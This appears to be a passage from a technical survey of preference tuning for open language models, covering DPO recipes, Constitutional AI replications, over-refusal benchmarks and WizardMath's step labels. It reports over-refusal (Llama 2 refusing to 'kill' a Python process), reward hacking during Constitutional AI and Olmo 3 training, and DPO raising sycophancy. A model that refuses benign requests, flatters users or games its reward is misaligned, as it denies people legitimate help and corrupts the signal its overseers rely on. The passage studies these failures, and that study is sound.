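After one epoch of DPO, the model ranked almost every training pair correctly, which is normally a sign of overfitting, but two more epochs raised its chat scores further. Longer DPO training helped only if the model had been through a single epoch of SFT, and made it worse after more. Tunstall and colleagues compared these settings on MT-Bench and released the model with the highest score, so its 7.34 is probably slightly inflated.

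They also print some sample answers, which they say they picked to show DPO's benefits. In one, a startup invests $8,000 in its first year and half as much in its second. The SFT model gives a total of $16,000, and the DPO model correctly gives $12,000. Asked about a third year, when the investment halves again, the DPO model correctly gives $2,000 but then puts the three-year total at $12,000 instead of $14,000. Training on GPT-4's preferences had made the answer more orderly, but the model's arithmetic was still unreliable.

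### Tülu 2: the same recipe at three sizes

Tunstall and colleagues had tested only a 7B model. Ivison and colleagues used the same DPO settings on Llama 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, after SFT on 326,154 examples, some written by humans and some by models. Training was stable at every size. DPO on the 70B model took about a week on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips. Each cell in the table below gives the score before and after DPO.

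| Size | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench | MMLU (knowledge) | TydiQA (multilingual) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 73.9 → 85.1 | 6.30 → 6.27 | 50.4 → 50.7 | 46.4 → 44.5 |
| 13B | 78.9 → 89.5 | 6.70 → 7.00 | 55.4 → 55.3 | 53.2 → 39.7 |
| 70B | 86.6 → 95.1 | 7.49 → 7.89 | 67.3 → 67.8 | 53.6 → 35.8 |

AlpacaEval rose by 11.2, 10.6 and 8.5 points. MT-Bench rose at the two larger sizes but not at 7B, even though GPT-4 scores both benchmarks. UltraFeedback's prompts resemble AlpacaEval's single instructions more than MT-Bench's two-turn conversations, which may explain part of the difference.

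Knowledge, measured by MMLU, barely changed. GSM8K scores for grade-school mathematics changed by +0.5, +3.5 and −1.5 points, with no clear trend. MT-Bench scores for mathematics and coding fell at all three sizes, with the largest drop in mathematics at 7B, from 3.30 to 2.35. Each of these MT-Bench scores is based on only ten two-turn questions, so any single drop could be noise, but it is harder to attribute all six to noise. Ivison and colleagues conclude that, outside multilingual tasks, DPO does not significantly change what a model can do. That is a fair reading of the larger tests, and it means that the improvement on AlpacaEval came mostly from how the model answered.

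The large loss was on TydiQA, which asks questions in several languages about a passage that contains the answer. At 70B, it lowered the average over seven benchmarks from 73.8 to 72.1. Without TydiQA, that average would have risen by about one point. Ivison and colleagues attribute the loss to the training data, which is mostly English, and suggest adding other languages. Another possible cause is longer replies, which TydiQA penalizes because it scores word overlap with a short reference answer. DPO lengthened the 7B model's AlpacaEval answers by 15% and those of the two larger models by about 40%, and only the larger models' TydiQA scores fell sharply. A shortage of training data in other languages should have hurt the 7B model as well.

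Tülu 2 also allows a fairer comparison with human feedback than Zephyr does, because Meta built Llama-2-Chat from the same pretrained models. On MT-Bench, Tülu 2 with DPO ties Llama-2-Chat at 7B, where both score 6.27, and leads by 7.89 to 6.86 at 70B. But Tülu 2 already matched or beat Llama-2-Chat at every size after SFT alone, so a higher score than Llama-2-Chat's is weak evidence for AI feedback.

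The choice of starting model mattered more than the feedback. Zephyr and the 7B Tülu 2 model were trained on the same preference dataset with the same DPO settings, but when Ivison and colleagues ran MT-Bench, Zephyr scored 7.35 and Tülu 2 scored 6.27. That gap is larger than any gain from DPO in either project.

### Tülu 3: new pairs for a stronger model

By late 2024 the original recipe had stopped working on better models. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) tried Zephyr's DPO settings and UltraFeedback on an early version of their SFT model, built from Llama 3.1 8B. Their benchmark average fell from 55.7 to 55.2. PPO with a reward model trained on UltraFeedback reached 55.5 at most, also below the SFT model.

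What helped was a small change to the loss. Length-normalized DPO divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the answer, $|y|$, so the margin becomes

$$\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

Suppose the preferred answer has 400 tokens and a log-ratio of +8, and the rejected one has 100 tokens and a log-ratio of +2. The model has raised the log-probability of every token by 0.02, so it has learned nothing about which answer is better. The length-normalized margin is zero, but ordinary DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ gives a margin of 0.6 and lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.437, purely because the preferred answer is longer.

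With this loss, $\beta = 5$ and one epoch of training, the average reached 57.3. Training for three epochs with otherwise identical settings lowered it to 53.4, well below the starting point. So Zephyr's finding that overfitting does no harm did not hold here.

Lambert and colleagues also rebuilt the data, keeping UltraFeedback's procedure but replacing GPT-4 with GPT-4o and using newer models to write the answers. They then added "on-policy" pairs, in which one answer came from their own SFT model and the other from a different model. Including these pairs gave a higher average score than using only other models' answers, probably because the pairs target the model's own mistakes. However, only 19,444 of the 271,409 pairs in the 8B model's final mix are labelled on-policy, so most of the data still came from other models.

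Adding new prompts helped, but making more pairs from the same prompts did not. Expanding UltraFeedback from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs by reusing its four answers left the average score about the same and slightly lowered AlpacaEval and GSM8K. The choice of judge mattered little. Lambert and colleagues had five models label the same 10,000 prompts and trained on each set of labels. GPT-4o's labels gave an average score of 57.3, those of the open Llama 3.1 405B gave 57.2, and those of Llama 3.1 70B, the weakest, gave 56.6. A developer could therefore replace the proprietary judge with an open one with almost no loss in quality.

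Some of the most useful pairs were made without a judge. For pairs that teach precise instruction-following, GPT-4o rewrote a prompt to drop or loosen one requirement, such as an exact number of paragraphs. An answer to the rewritten prompt then served as the rejected answer to the original. Nearly 20,000 such pairs clearly raised the score on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. Similar datasets for mathematics and coding improved neither skill.

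The next table shows each stage's average score over the benchmark suite, with its AlpacaEval 2 score in brackets. AlpacaEval 2 is a harder version of AlpacaEval, and the variant used here corrects for answer length. The last stage rewards answers that a program can verify.

| Size | After SFT | After DPO | After verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 60.6 (12.4) | 64.7 (33.5) | 65.1 (34.5) |
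| 70B | 72.6 (26.3) | 76.2 (49.6) | 76.2 (49.8) |
| 405B | 77.5 (30.4) | 79.6 (49.8) | 80.7 (51.4) |

DPO produced most of the improvement after SFT, and chat scores rose most. Unlike in Tülu 2, some other skills also improved. At 8B, DPO raised GSM8K from 76.2 to 84.3 and MATH from 31.5 to 42.0, although coding fell by 2 to 3 points. But preference pairs did not improve mathematics reliably. At 405B, MATH fell from 63.4 to 59.9 and recovered only in the last stage.

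### Olmo 3: the gap between the two answers

A year later, researchers at the same institute described a family of models whose training data and code are all public (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). They tried to update the UltraFeedback procedure again, using GPT-4.1 as the judge and a stronger pool of models, but the new preference pairs did no better on average than those from OLMo 2, the previous generation. The results below are for a 7B model, averaged over nine benchmarks.

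| Preference data | Average | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 51.9 | 23.8 |
| Old pairs from OLMo 2 | 55.5 | 35.2 |
| New judge and new models | 55.4 | 47.5 |
| The same, with weak models always included | 56.3 | 44.4 |
| The same, with the lowest-scored answer as the rejected one | 57.4 | 47.0 |
| Large model's answer against small model's, no judge | 57.6 | 46.1 |
| Judged pairs and large-against-small pairs together | 60.4 | 49.8 |

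The new judge and models raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 12 points over the old pairs, but instruction-following and reasoning got worse and canceled the gain. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the models in the pool had all become so good that the chosen and rejected answers hardly differed. So they made the rejected answers worse, first by ensuring that weak models answered every prompt, and then by always rejecting the lowest-scored answer.

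Zephyr, by contrast, chose the rejected answer at random. The approaches probably differ because of the models available at the time. UltraFeedback's pool included Alpaca-7B, so even a randomly chosen rejected answer was often poor. When the pool contains only strong models, random choice produces many pairs whose labels are little better than chance.

Ettinger and colleagues also made pairs without asking a model to judge the answers. Qwen3 32B, a capable open model from Alibaba, wrote the preferred answer, and Qwen3 0.6B, a tiny model from the same family, wrote the rejected one. They call this delta learning because it relies on the difference between the two answers. It worked as well as using judged pairs, which raises doubts about how much of the benefit of AI feedback comes from the judge's ability to tell which answer is better. In many pairs, knowing which model wrote each answer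 would have been enough to pick the preferred one.

Combining the two kinds of pairs gave the best average, and Ettinger and colleagues conclude that they complement each other. That conclusion depends heavily on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning puzzles, which accounts for more than two thirds of the combined data's advantage over delta learning alone. The combined data scored 66.9 on this benchmark, while neither kind of pair alone scored above 53.6.

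The same project repeated Zephyr's most informative comparison on a stronger model, Olmo 3 Think, which reasons in writing before it answers. More SFT on Qwen3 32B's answers lowered the model's average score from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO with those same answers preferred over Qwen3 0.6B's raised it from 70.3 to 72.9. Both projects, two years apart and with different data, found that answers no longer worth imitating can still be useful in preference pairs.

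Training on the pairs also increased sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often Olmo 3 7B goes along with a user when it shouldn't. The rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through the later reinforcement learning. Training only on the pairs judged by GPT-4.1 led to less of this behavior than training only on the large-against-small pairs. A judge may therefore be worth paying for because of benefits that average benchmark scores don't measure.

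### Judge scores as rewards during online training

All the training described so far is offline. Olmo 3's last training stage was online, using a version of GRPO, and it included chat prompts that have no checkable answer. For these, Qwen3 32B scored each new answer between 0 and 1, and the score was used directly as the reward. For some prompts, Qwen3 was also given a reference answer. Chat made up about a fifth of the prompts for the Think model and 29% for Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without writing out its reasoning first. The rest were mathematics, coding and instruction-following tasks with automatic checks.

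The judge mainly helped to preserve the quality of the model's replies. When Ettinger and colleagues trained only on instruction-following tasks, IFEval rose and AlpacaEval fell, because the model learned to satisfy the checks at the expense of writing good replies. When they trained on the full mixture, IFEval rose by a similar amount and AlpacaEval stayed high. They credit the judge's reward for this, but the mixture also added mathematics and code, so the experiment doesn't isolate the judge's contribution. With mixed training, the model also earned less reward in each area than when it trained on that area alone, but it did no worse on the benchmarks, which suggests that some of the extra reward in the single-area runs came from reward hacking.

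There is little evidence that the judge's scores made the models more helpful than DPO already had. On AlpacaEval 2, the 7B Instruct model scored 21.8 after SFT, 43.3 after DPO and 40.9 after online training. The 32B model scored 42.2, 69.7 and 59.8 at the same stages. Online training did improve mathematics, raising the 32B model's score on the 2024 AIME competition from 35.2 to 67.8.

Several studies from 2026 try to get better feedback from the judge by giving it a rubric for each prompt. Gunjal and colleagues included a sample rubric item for a physics question in the instructions to their rubric-writing model. The item requires the answer to state that total mechanical energy is the same before and after the event. Each item has to be self-contained so that a judge without expert knowledge can apply it.

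The model that writes the rubric can also make mistakes. In *C2* (2026), the researchers read 80 rubrics by Qwen3-8B without knowing which model had written them, and found that 17 left out a key requirement of the prompt. After they trained Qwen3-8B to write better rubrics, the number fell to 8. Such omissions matter more in training than in evaluation, because a model that gets no reward for meeting a requirement may stop meeting it.

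*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) breaks broad criteria down into finer ones. Training on real user prompts with its rubrics as the reward raised that reward by up to 160% for Qwen3-4B and 60% for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 10% to 20% for earlier rubric methods. Both models also improved on two separate benchmarks, one of general abilities and one of difficult medical conversations. These gains are better evidence of improvement than the higher reward, which shows only that the models are learning what the judge scores.

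Studies now often use open models at every stage. *MatrixReward* (2026) trains Qwen3-8B with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the judge and DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the rubric writer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is the smaller model in a family whose largest member, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), outperformed all earlier open models on reasoning benchmarks. UltraFeedback is also still in use. The study takes 2,560 of its prompts and gives DeepSeek-V4-Flash the four original answers to each, so that it can write three to five criteria that distinguish them. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also scores all four of the study's benchmarks, which weakens the evaluation because a model that had only learned this judge's preferences would score higher on all of them.

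Gains on chat benchmarks can also hide losses elsewhere, as they did with Tülu 2. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) tested Rubicon-Preview, an open model that its developers trained from Qwen3-30B-A3B with rubric rewards. Rubicon-Preview beat the original model on several tests of open-ended writing, most clearly on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. But it did worse on IFEval and IFBench, which test whether a model follows precise instructions. The study's remedy is to have a judge with a rubric assess the qualities that need judgment, and to use small programs to check requirements such as length and format.

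## Making open models less harmful

GPT-4's scores in UltraFeedback did not measure whether an answer could do harm, so an answer that fully carries out a harmful request can score well for following instructions. After training on these scores, Tülu 2 had very low toxicity, but Zephyr had very high toxicity.

### Toxicity after training for helpfulness

Ivison and colleagues measured toxicity with ToxiGen, a set of prompts meant to elicit hateful statements about particular groups. They ran 500 prompts per group and used a small classifier to label each output as toxic or not. The score is the percentage of outputs labeled toxic.

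| Model | Base model | After SFT | After DPO on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 7B | 77.3 | 7.0 | 0.5 |
| Tülu 2 13B | 85.7 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Tülu 2 70B | 84.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Zephyr 7B | – | – | 64.0 |

Supervised fine-tuning produced most of the reduction in toxicity. At 7B, it accounted for 70.3 points of the 76.8-point drop, and at the larger sizes it left almost no toxicity for DPO to remove. Some of the drop may come from the test format, because the base models continued the raw text while the fine-tuned models received it inside a chat request.

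Zephyr had the same feedback data and DPO settings as Tülu 2, yet produced toxic text in 64.0% of cases. Tunstall and colleagues say they were aiming for helpfulness and did not consider safety. The two models differ in both base model and SFT data, so comparing them doesn't isolate a cause. Ivison and colleagues tested only the finished Zephyr, so it is unclear whether DPO raised or lowered its toxicity.

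The SFT data is a likely cause, since changing it alone can change toxicity greatly. Llama 2 7B's toxicity was 39.9% after SFT on the older Tülu mixture, 12.6% after ShareGPT (chat logs that users had shared) and 7.0% after the Tülu 2 mixture. Wang and colleagues found an even wider range when they fine-tuned the original Llama 7B on one dataset at a time. Its toxicity fell from 85.4% to 3.9% with GPT4-Alpaca, whose answers came from GPT-4, but rose to 89.0% with Self-Instruct, whose answers came from the original GPT-3.

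The filters that removed unhelpful dialogues from Zephyr's SFT data may also have removed refusals, leaving few refusals for DPO to reinforce. This is a guess, and neither project tested it.

### The Constitutional AI procedure

The alternative is to ask directly for feedback about harm. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) did this at Anthropic in *Constitutional AI*, using proprietary models of up to 52 billion parameters. They replaced human labels for harm with a "constitution", a short list of written principles.

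The procedure starts with a model trained on human feedback only to be helpful, so it complies with most requests. In the paper's example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbor's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The developers then prompt the model to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer. It responds that using someone else's wifi like this invades their privacy and may be illegal. They next prompt it to rewrite the answer, and the new version advises against getting into the neighbor's wifi and warns of legal trouble. The developers pair the user's question with the revised answer and leave out the steps in between.

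Bai and colleagues repeated this critique and revision four times for each of 182,831 prompts, drawing one of 16 principles at random each time. People wrote 42,496 of the prompts, and a model generated the rest. Bai and colleagues then fine-tuned a pretrained model on all the revisions. To keep it useful, they also trained it on the helpful model's answers to 135,296 ordinary prompts.

The critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but the revisions were still generally less harmful. Large models revised about as well without a critique, while smaller models did better with one. This matters for open models because most replications use small models. Using more principles did not make the revisions less harmful. *C3AI* (2025) also found that a long list isn't necessary, and built an effective constitution from 15 of 58 candidate principles.

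In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A feedback model compares them using a randomly chosen principle, such as preferring the less harmful answer. Bai and colleagues recorded the probabilities the feedback model gave to "A" and "B", instead of only the winner. If A gets 0.6 and B gets 0.2, rescaling them to add up to 1 produces a label of 75% for A.

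A reward model can learn from such a label $q$ by minimizing

$$-q \log \sigma(d) - (1-q)\log \sigma(-d),$$

where $d$ is the score of answer A minus the score of answer B. The loss is lowest when $\sigma(d) = q$, so a label of 75% corresponds to a gap of 1.1. With a plain verdict for A, $q$ is 1 and a larger gap always lowers the loss. Bai and colleagues got much better results from the graded labels. When they let the feedback model reason in writing first, it became nearly certain of every choice, so they limited its probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Without the limit, the trained model gave more extreme answers.

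The reward model learned from 182,831 of these AI comparisons about harm and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. Constitutional AI therefore replaced human labels with AI labels only for harm. The helpful model that wrote the first answers was also trained on human feedback.

At a given level of helpfulness, crowdworkers who chatted with the 52B models judged those trained on AI harmlessness labels to be less harmful than those trained on human labels for both qualities. Part of this advantage came from a better definition of harmlessness rather than from the source of the labels. Bai and colleagues told these crowdworkers to prefer an explained objection to a bare refusal when both were equally harmless. The human labels in the training data were collected earlier, when workers simply chose the more harmless answer and so often rewarded evasion.

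Too much training led to reward hacking. The model became harsh toward users or added stock reassurance, such as the phrase "valued exactly as you are" in reply to a question about race. Rewriting the principles to discourage accusatory answers seemed to help.

### Two replications with open models

Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024) adapted Constitutional AI to Mistral 7B, and Zhang's *Constitution or Collapse?* (2025) adapted it to Llama 3 8B. Both used DPO instead of a reward model with PPO.

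| | Hugging Face | Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
| Writer of the revisions | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3 8B, after SFT on GPT-4's answers |
| Preferred answer in each pair | Always the revision | GPT-4o's choice between two new answers |
| Training data about harm | 21,300 revisions, 21,300 pairs | 10,000 revisions, 5,000 pairs |
| Harm, baseline → trained model | Safe answers to 5 → 10 of 10 prompts | Attacks succeeded in 71% → 42% of cases |
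| MT-Bench, baseline → trained model | About 6.25 → 6.38 (SFT only) | 6.05 → 5.46 |

Hugging Face assumed that every revision was better than the answer it replaced, so it did not need a judge to rank answers. This saves work, but the assumption can be wrong when the critique misses the problem, and Hugging Face found that this sometimes happened.

Its safety result is encouraging but comes from only ten prompts. The constitutional model avoided undesirable content on all ten, while a baseline also trained with SFT and DPO did so on five. With a well-known jailbreak prompt added, the numbers fell to five and one. The constitutional model scored the same after SFT alone as after SFT and DPO, so the preference pairs showed no benefit in this small test.

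The MT-Bench gain came from adding 15% of the constitutional data to UltraChat, the dialogues that Zephyr also used. Hugging Face puts this at about 32,000 examples, probably a mistake for 3,200, since the SFT half of the data had only 21,300. Hugging Face attributes the gain to Mistral 7B Instruct, a strong chat model whose style the new model partly copied. The gain is therefore weak evidence that training against harm makes a model more helpful, though it shows that a model can be trained against harm and still become more helpful.

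Zhang's harm result is more informative because it comes from HeX-PHI, an established set of harmful requests. The success rate of attacks fell by 29 percentage points, or 41% of its starting value. The paper's abstract wrongly attributes this result to MT-Bench, which measured helpfulness.

Refusals of toxic questions, which Zhang blames for the loss of helpfulness, are unlikely to explain much of it, because MT-Bench consists of ordinary questions. The first-turn score fell only from 6.84 to 6.63, while the second-turn score fell from 5.28 to 4.28. A more likely cause is that the model kept repeating polite closing sentences at the end of an answer. Zhang traced this repetition to the revisions, many of which contained strings of repeated emojis.

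Zhang concludes that small models may be too weak to improve themselves, and that this ability emerges only in larger models. The experiment can't support that conclusion, because it tested only one model size and the fault came from training data that a filter could have cleaned. Zhang also used only harmful prompts in both constitutional stages of training. Bai and colleagues mixed in helpful examples throughout, and Hugging Face used all of UltraChat during SFT, which may be why its 7B model kept its MT-Bench score.

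### Critique and revision without training

More recent studies have tested critique and revision on their own, with the model revising its answer before the user sees it. *Statutory AI* (Delage, Canu and colleagues, 2026) compared four rounds of this process based on Bai and colleagues' principles with one round based on articles of the French penal code, using 1,000 adversarial prompts. GPT-5 judged whether the answers were harmful.

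| Model | Harmful first answers | After revision by general principles | After revision by legal articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 80.6% | 29.5% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 57.3% | 14.9% | 5.0% |

Even the small Mistral model could repair most of its harmful answers, which supports using such models to write revisions for training. Changing the judge changed the scores considerably, but not their order. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, Mistral's three scores were 94.1%, 42.8% and 30.3%.

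The advantage of legal articles is less certain. Delage and colleagues tested only prompts that fit one of five areas of criminal law, such as fraud or discrimination, for which they had selected articles by hand. Their revision prompt was also stricter, ruling out harmful content even in fiction, which may explain part of the advantage. The legal version took less than half as long, though, because it needed only one round.

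The Swiss AI Initiative aligned its open model Apertus with principles derived from Swiss constitutional values, according to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026).

Some small models are poor critics of harmful answers. *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (Chacón Menke and Phan, 2025) tested four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 90 harmful prompts, after disabling their built-in refusals so that only the critique could make them safer. The two models based on Llama 3.1 improved substantially. Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 often failed to identify the harm, and some critiques suggested ways to improve a harmful answer.

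Disabling the refusals may have caused some of these failures. It lowered Qwen2.5's score on a test of everyday moral judgments from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but lowered Llama 3.1's by less than a point. The results therefore don't reliably show which model family makes the better critic. But they show why developers should read a sample of critiques before training on the revisions, especially if, like Hugging Face, they label every revision as the better answer.

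### Over-refusal

After training on answers from OpenAI's models, some of Wang and colleagues' larger models were less toxic on ToxiGen than GPT-4 (10.6%). The researchers suspected that their larger models had overfitted to refusals and were declining anything even moderately toxic. A model that refused every request would score 0%, the best possible result.

Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request, usually because it sounds dangerous. XSTest, a benchmark for over-refusal, includes the question of how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. Llama 2 refused to answer, replying that it could not help to harm "any living being, including a Python process".

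Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measure both kinds of failure:

$$\text{over-refusal rate} = P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{benign prompt}),$$

$$\text{harmful compliance rate} = P(\text{unsafe answer} \mid \text{harmful prompt}).$$

Measuring over-refusal requires benign prompts that resemble harmful ones, and a way to recognize a refusal. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that an ordinary safety classifier can't identify refusals, because it correctly labels them as safe, so the study searches for typical refusal phrases instead. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses a language model to classify responses as direct answers, direct refusals or indirect refusals, and counts both kinds of refusal. It uses 214 safe prompts from XSTest and 962 from OR-Bench, a larger benchmark of the same kind.

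Neither Hugging Face nor Zhang ran such a test. They measured helpfulness with MT-Bench, which has few questions that sound dangerous, so their models could have become far too cautious without losing many points.

Al Hasan and Biswas tested more than 20 open models. The following rates are from OR-Bench, with Llama 3.3 70B as the evaluator.

| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
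| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.26% | 4.36% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.04% | 13.79% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B were almost equally safe, but Llama refused benign prompts 14 times as often. Airavata, an Indian model, did badly on both measures. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between the two rates across all the models (−0.03), and concluded that how often a model over-refuses is essentially useless for predicting its safety.

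That conclusion depends heavily on Airavata. Without it, the published scores give a correlation of about −0.38, which suggests a moderate trade-off, although the sample is too small to be sure. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found a much stronger link, with a rank correlation of 0.84 between refusing harmful prompts and refusing benign ones. Al Hasan and Biswas measure safety differently, counting an answer as safe if it engages with a harmful prompt and corrects its premise, so a model can be safe in their test while refusing very little. Qwen2.5 7B's low rates on both measures show that the trade-off is common but avoidable.

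Low toxicity can also hide over-refusal of prompts about particular groups. ToxiGen includes benign prompts as well as hateful ones, and Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of the benign prompts that mentioned Jewish people. In one case, Llama 3 8B refused to respond to a user who expressed pride in being Jewish.

Evaluators agree much more about refusals than about harm. When Al Hasan and Biswas repeated their evaluation with Qwen2.5 32B as the second evaluator, the two evaluators' over-refusal rates had a correlation of 0.99, but their harmful compliance rates had a correlation of only 0.36. Most disagreements involved answers that gave partial help or included a disclaimer. A human check of 50 disagreements does not show which evaluator to trust, because the human judgments reportedly matched one evaluator in 47 cases and the other in 41, which is impossible if the two disagreed in all 50.

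The choice of benchmark matters even more. Qwen2.5 7B, which looks nearly perfect on OR-Bench, did far worse in *OPIUM* (2026), where it complied with 32.5% of harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark and fully answered only 56.3% of benign prompts from FalseReject, a test of over-refusal. The remaining responses to benign prompts included partial answers as well as refusals. Strengthening the model's internal refusal signal cut harmful compliance to 14.1%, but also cut full answers to benign prompts to 38.4%. The study's own method raised full answers to 61.3% but left harmful compliance at 27.5%, losing most of the safety gain from the stronger refusal signal.

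Current models seldom over-refuse, at least in biology. *BioTIER* (2026) tested 52 models on benign biology prompts, and most of the models complied more than 98% of the time. Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was in a slightly more cautious group that complied 95.3% to 97.8% of the time. When the researchers retested four leading models in July 2026, three models' scores on harmful prompts had moved by 12 to 28 points, but all four models' scores on benign prompts were within about 2 points of their earlier values.

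## Labelling solution steps with a stronger model: WizardMath

Unlike helpfulness and harm, most mathematics problems have an answer that a program can check, but a right answer can still come from wrong reasoning. Suppose a problem asks how many meters of fence go around a square garden with 4-meter sides, and a model solves it in three steps (the scores are invented):

| Step | Score |
|---|---|
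| 1. Each side of the garden is 4 meters long. | 0.97 |
| 2. The distance around a square is its side times itself, so 4 × 4 = 16. | 0.08 |
| 3. The garden needs 16 meters of fence. | 0.90 |

The answer is right, but the second step computes the garden's area. With 5-meter sides, the same method would give 25 meters instead of 20. A reward based only on the final answer would encourage the model to use this method again.

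On hard problems, solutions with correct final answers often contain a wrong step. For *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), people with doctoral-level mathematical training checked solutions by open Qwen and Llama models step by step. Among solutions with correct final answers, 3.5% contained a wrong step on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems.

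A process reward model can give step 2 a low score even though the answer is right, but it needs labels for individual steps to learn this. OpenAI hired people to label the steps of solutions to MATH problems for its PRM800K dataset, but such work is slow and expensive, and it requires mathematical skill. WizardMath, from Microsoft and the Shenzhen Institute of Advanced Technology, used GPT-4 to label the steps instead.

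### Rewriting and ranking the problems

WizardMath started from the training problems of GSM8K and MATH, about 7,500 each. GPT-4 rewrote them over several rounds, making some easier and others harder, for example by adding conditions or reasoning steps. WizardMath then removed problems that closely resembled the benchmarks' test questions, which left 418,000. GPT-4 also wrote the step-by-step answers for SFT.

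Rewriting a problem can remove information needed to solve it. In one example in *WizardMath*, the original problem says that a snake is 10 feet long and its head is one-tenth of that length. The rewritten version says only that the head is "a certain fraction" of the length, so the problem has no numerical answer.

To allow for differences in quality, the developers trained an instruction reward model, which scores the problem and ignores the solution. GPT-4 ranked versions of a problem by difficulty and clarity, and the model learned from pairs in that ranking with the loss

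$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{problem}} = -\log \sigma(r_j - r_k - m),$$

where $r_j$ is the score of the higher-ranked problem, $r_k$ that of the lower-ranked one, and $m$ a margin by which the first should exceed the second. Apart from the margin, this is the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

GPT-4's rankings were sometimes odd. In a printed sample of six problems, it ranked a confused question about reading novels in a year of "12 or 13 months due to a leap year" above a clear question about running sprints. Its explanation was that the first question was complex, although it could be clearer. Ranking by difficulty and clarity together can therefore favor a problem that is hard only because it makes no sense.

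### Marking the steps

Next, the model sampled five solutions to each problem. GPT-4 marked every step as 1 (correct), 0 (ambiguous or unhelpful) or −1 (incorrect) and gave a reason for each mark. GPT-4 had no answer key, because nobody had solved the rewritten problems independently.

The process reward model learned to predict whether each step was correct. If $y_i$ is 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one, and $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's score between 0 and 1, the loss for a solution with $L$ steps is

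$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{L} \big[\, y_i \log \hat{y}_i + (1-y_i) \log (1-\hat{y}_i) \,\big].$$

*WizardMath* omits the leading minus sign from the loss formula. Minimizing the formula as printed would train the model to give correct steps low scores and incorrect steps high ones. With the sign restored, a score of 0.08 for the wrong step about the garden adds 0.08 to the loss, while a score of 0.90 would add 2.30.

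GPT-4's instructions have a more serious flaw. GPT-4 is supposed to mark a step −1 if it leads to a wrong final answer, and otherwise 1 or 0. Taken literally, this rule means that the wrong step about the garden would not be marked −1, even though a process reward model should catch this kind of error. The prompt also includes instructions to check each step's logic and calculation, so the labels probably depended on which instruction GPT-4 followed.

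Some of the labels are also clearly wrong. In a printed solution for the cosine of 120°, one step defines cosine as the opposite side divided by the hypotenuse, which is the sine. GPT-4 marked this step as correct, then rejected the next step for using the same definition.

### The reward and the minimum-step rule

In the last stage, PPO trained the model to maximize

$$r = r_{\text{problem}} \times \min(\hat{y}_1, \ldots, \hat{y}_L),$$

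the problem's score times the lowest step score.

The garden solution shows why the developers used the minimum step score. Its step scores average 0.65, which suggests a mediocre solution rather than a wrong one. Adding seven trivial steps that each scored 0.97 would raise the average to 0.87, so averaging rewards padding. The minimum would stay at 0.08. Multiplying the step scores would also give this solution a low score, but it would penalize length too, since ten sound steps at 0.95 each have a product of only 0.60. With the minimum, however, a single mistaken low score is enough to give a sound solution a low score.

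In an example from *WizardMath*, a solution adds up the animals on a farm and in a zoo but omits the zoo's 20 sheep, so its answer is 100 instead of 120. The process reward model gave each of the first six steps at least 0.92, the faulty addition 0.11 and the final answer 0.06. An outcome reward model, which gives the whole solution one score, gave it 0.89.

The problem's score is the same for every solution to that problem, so it can't help PPO distinguish good solutions from bad ones. It gives clear, difficult problems more weight in training. Anyone copying the method would need to make sure that these scores are positive. The ranking loss fixes only the differences between scores, so a score can be negative, and multiplying by a negative score would give the worst solution the highest reward.

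### Results by version

The paper's first version, from 2023, used a different procedure from the one above. The two versions report very different scores for the 70B model, which is built on Llama 2.

| | 2023 version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Answers for SFT | About 15,000, by an early WizardLM 70B model | 418,000, by GPT-4 |
| Step labels | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
| GSM8K after SFT alone | – | 89.5 |
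| GSM8K, finished model | 81.6 | 92.8 |
| MATH after SFT alone | – | 54.4 |
| MATH, finished model | 22.7 | 58.6 |

The 2023 WizardMath model slightly outperformed ChatGPT on GSM8K, which was remarkable for an open model at the time. By late 2024, the best proprietary models had overtaken both versions of WizardMath.

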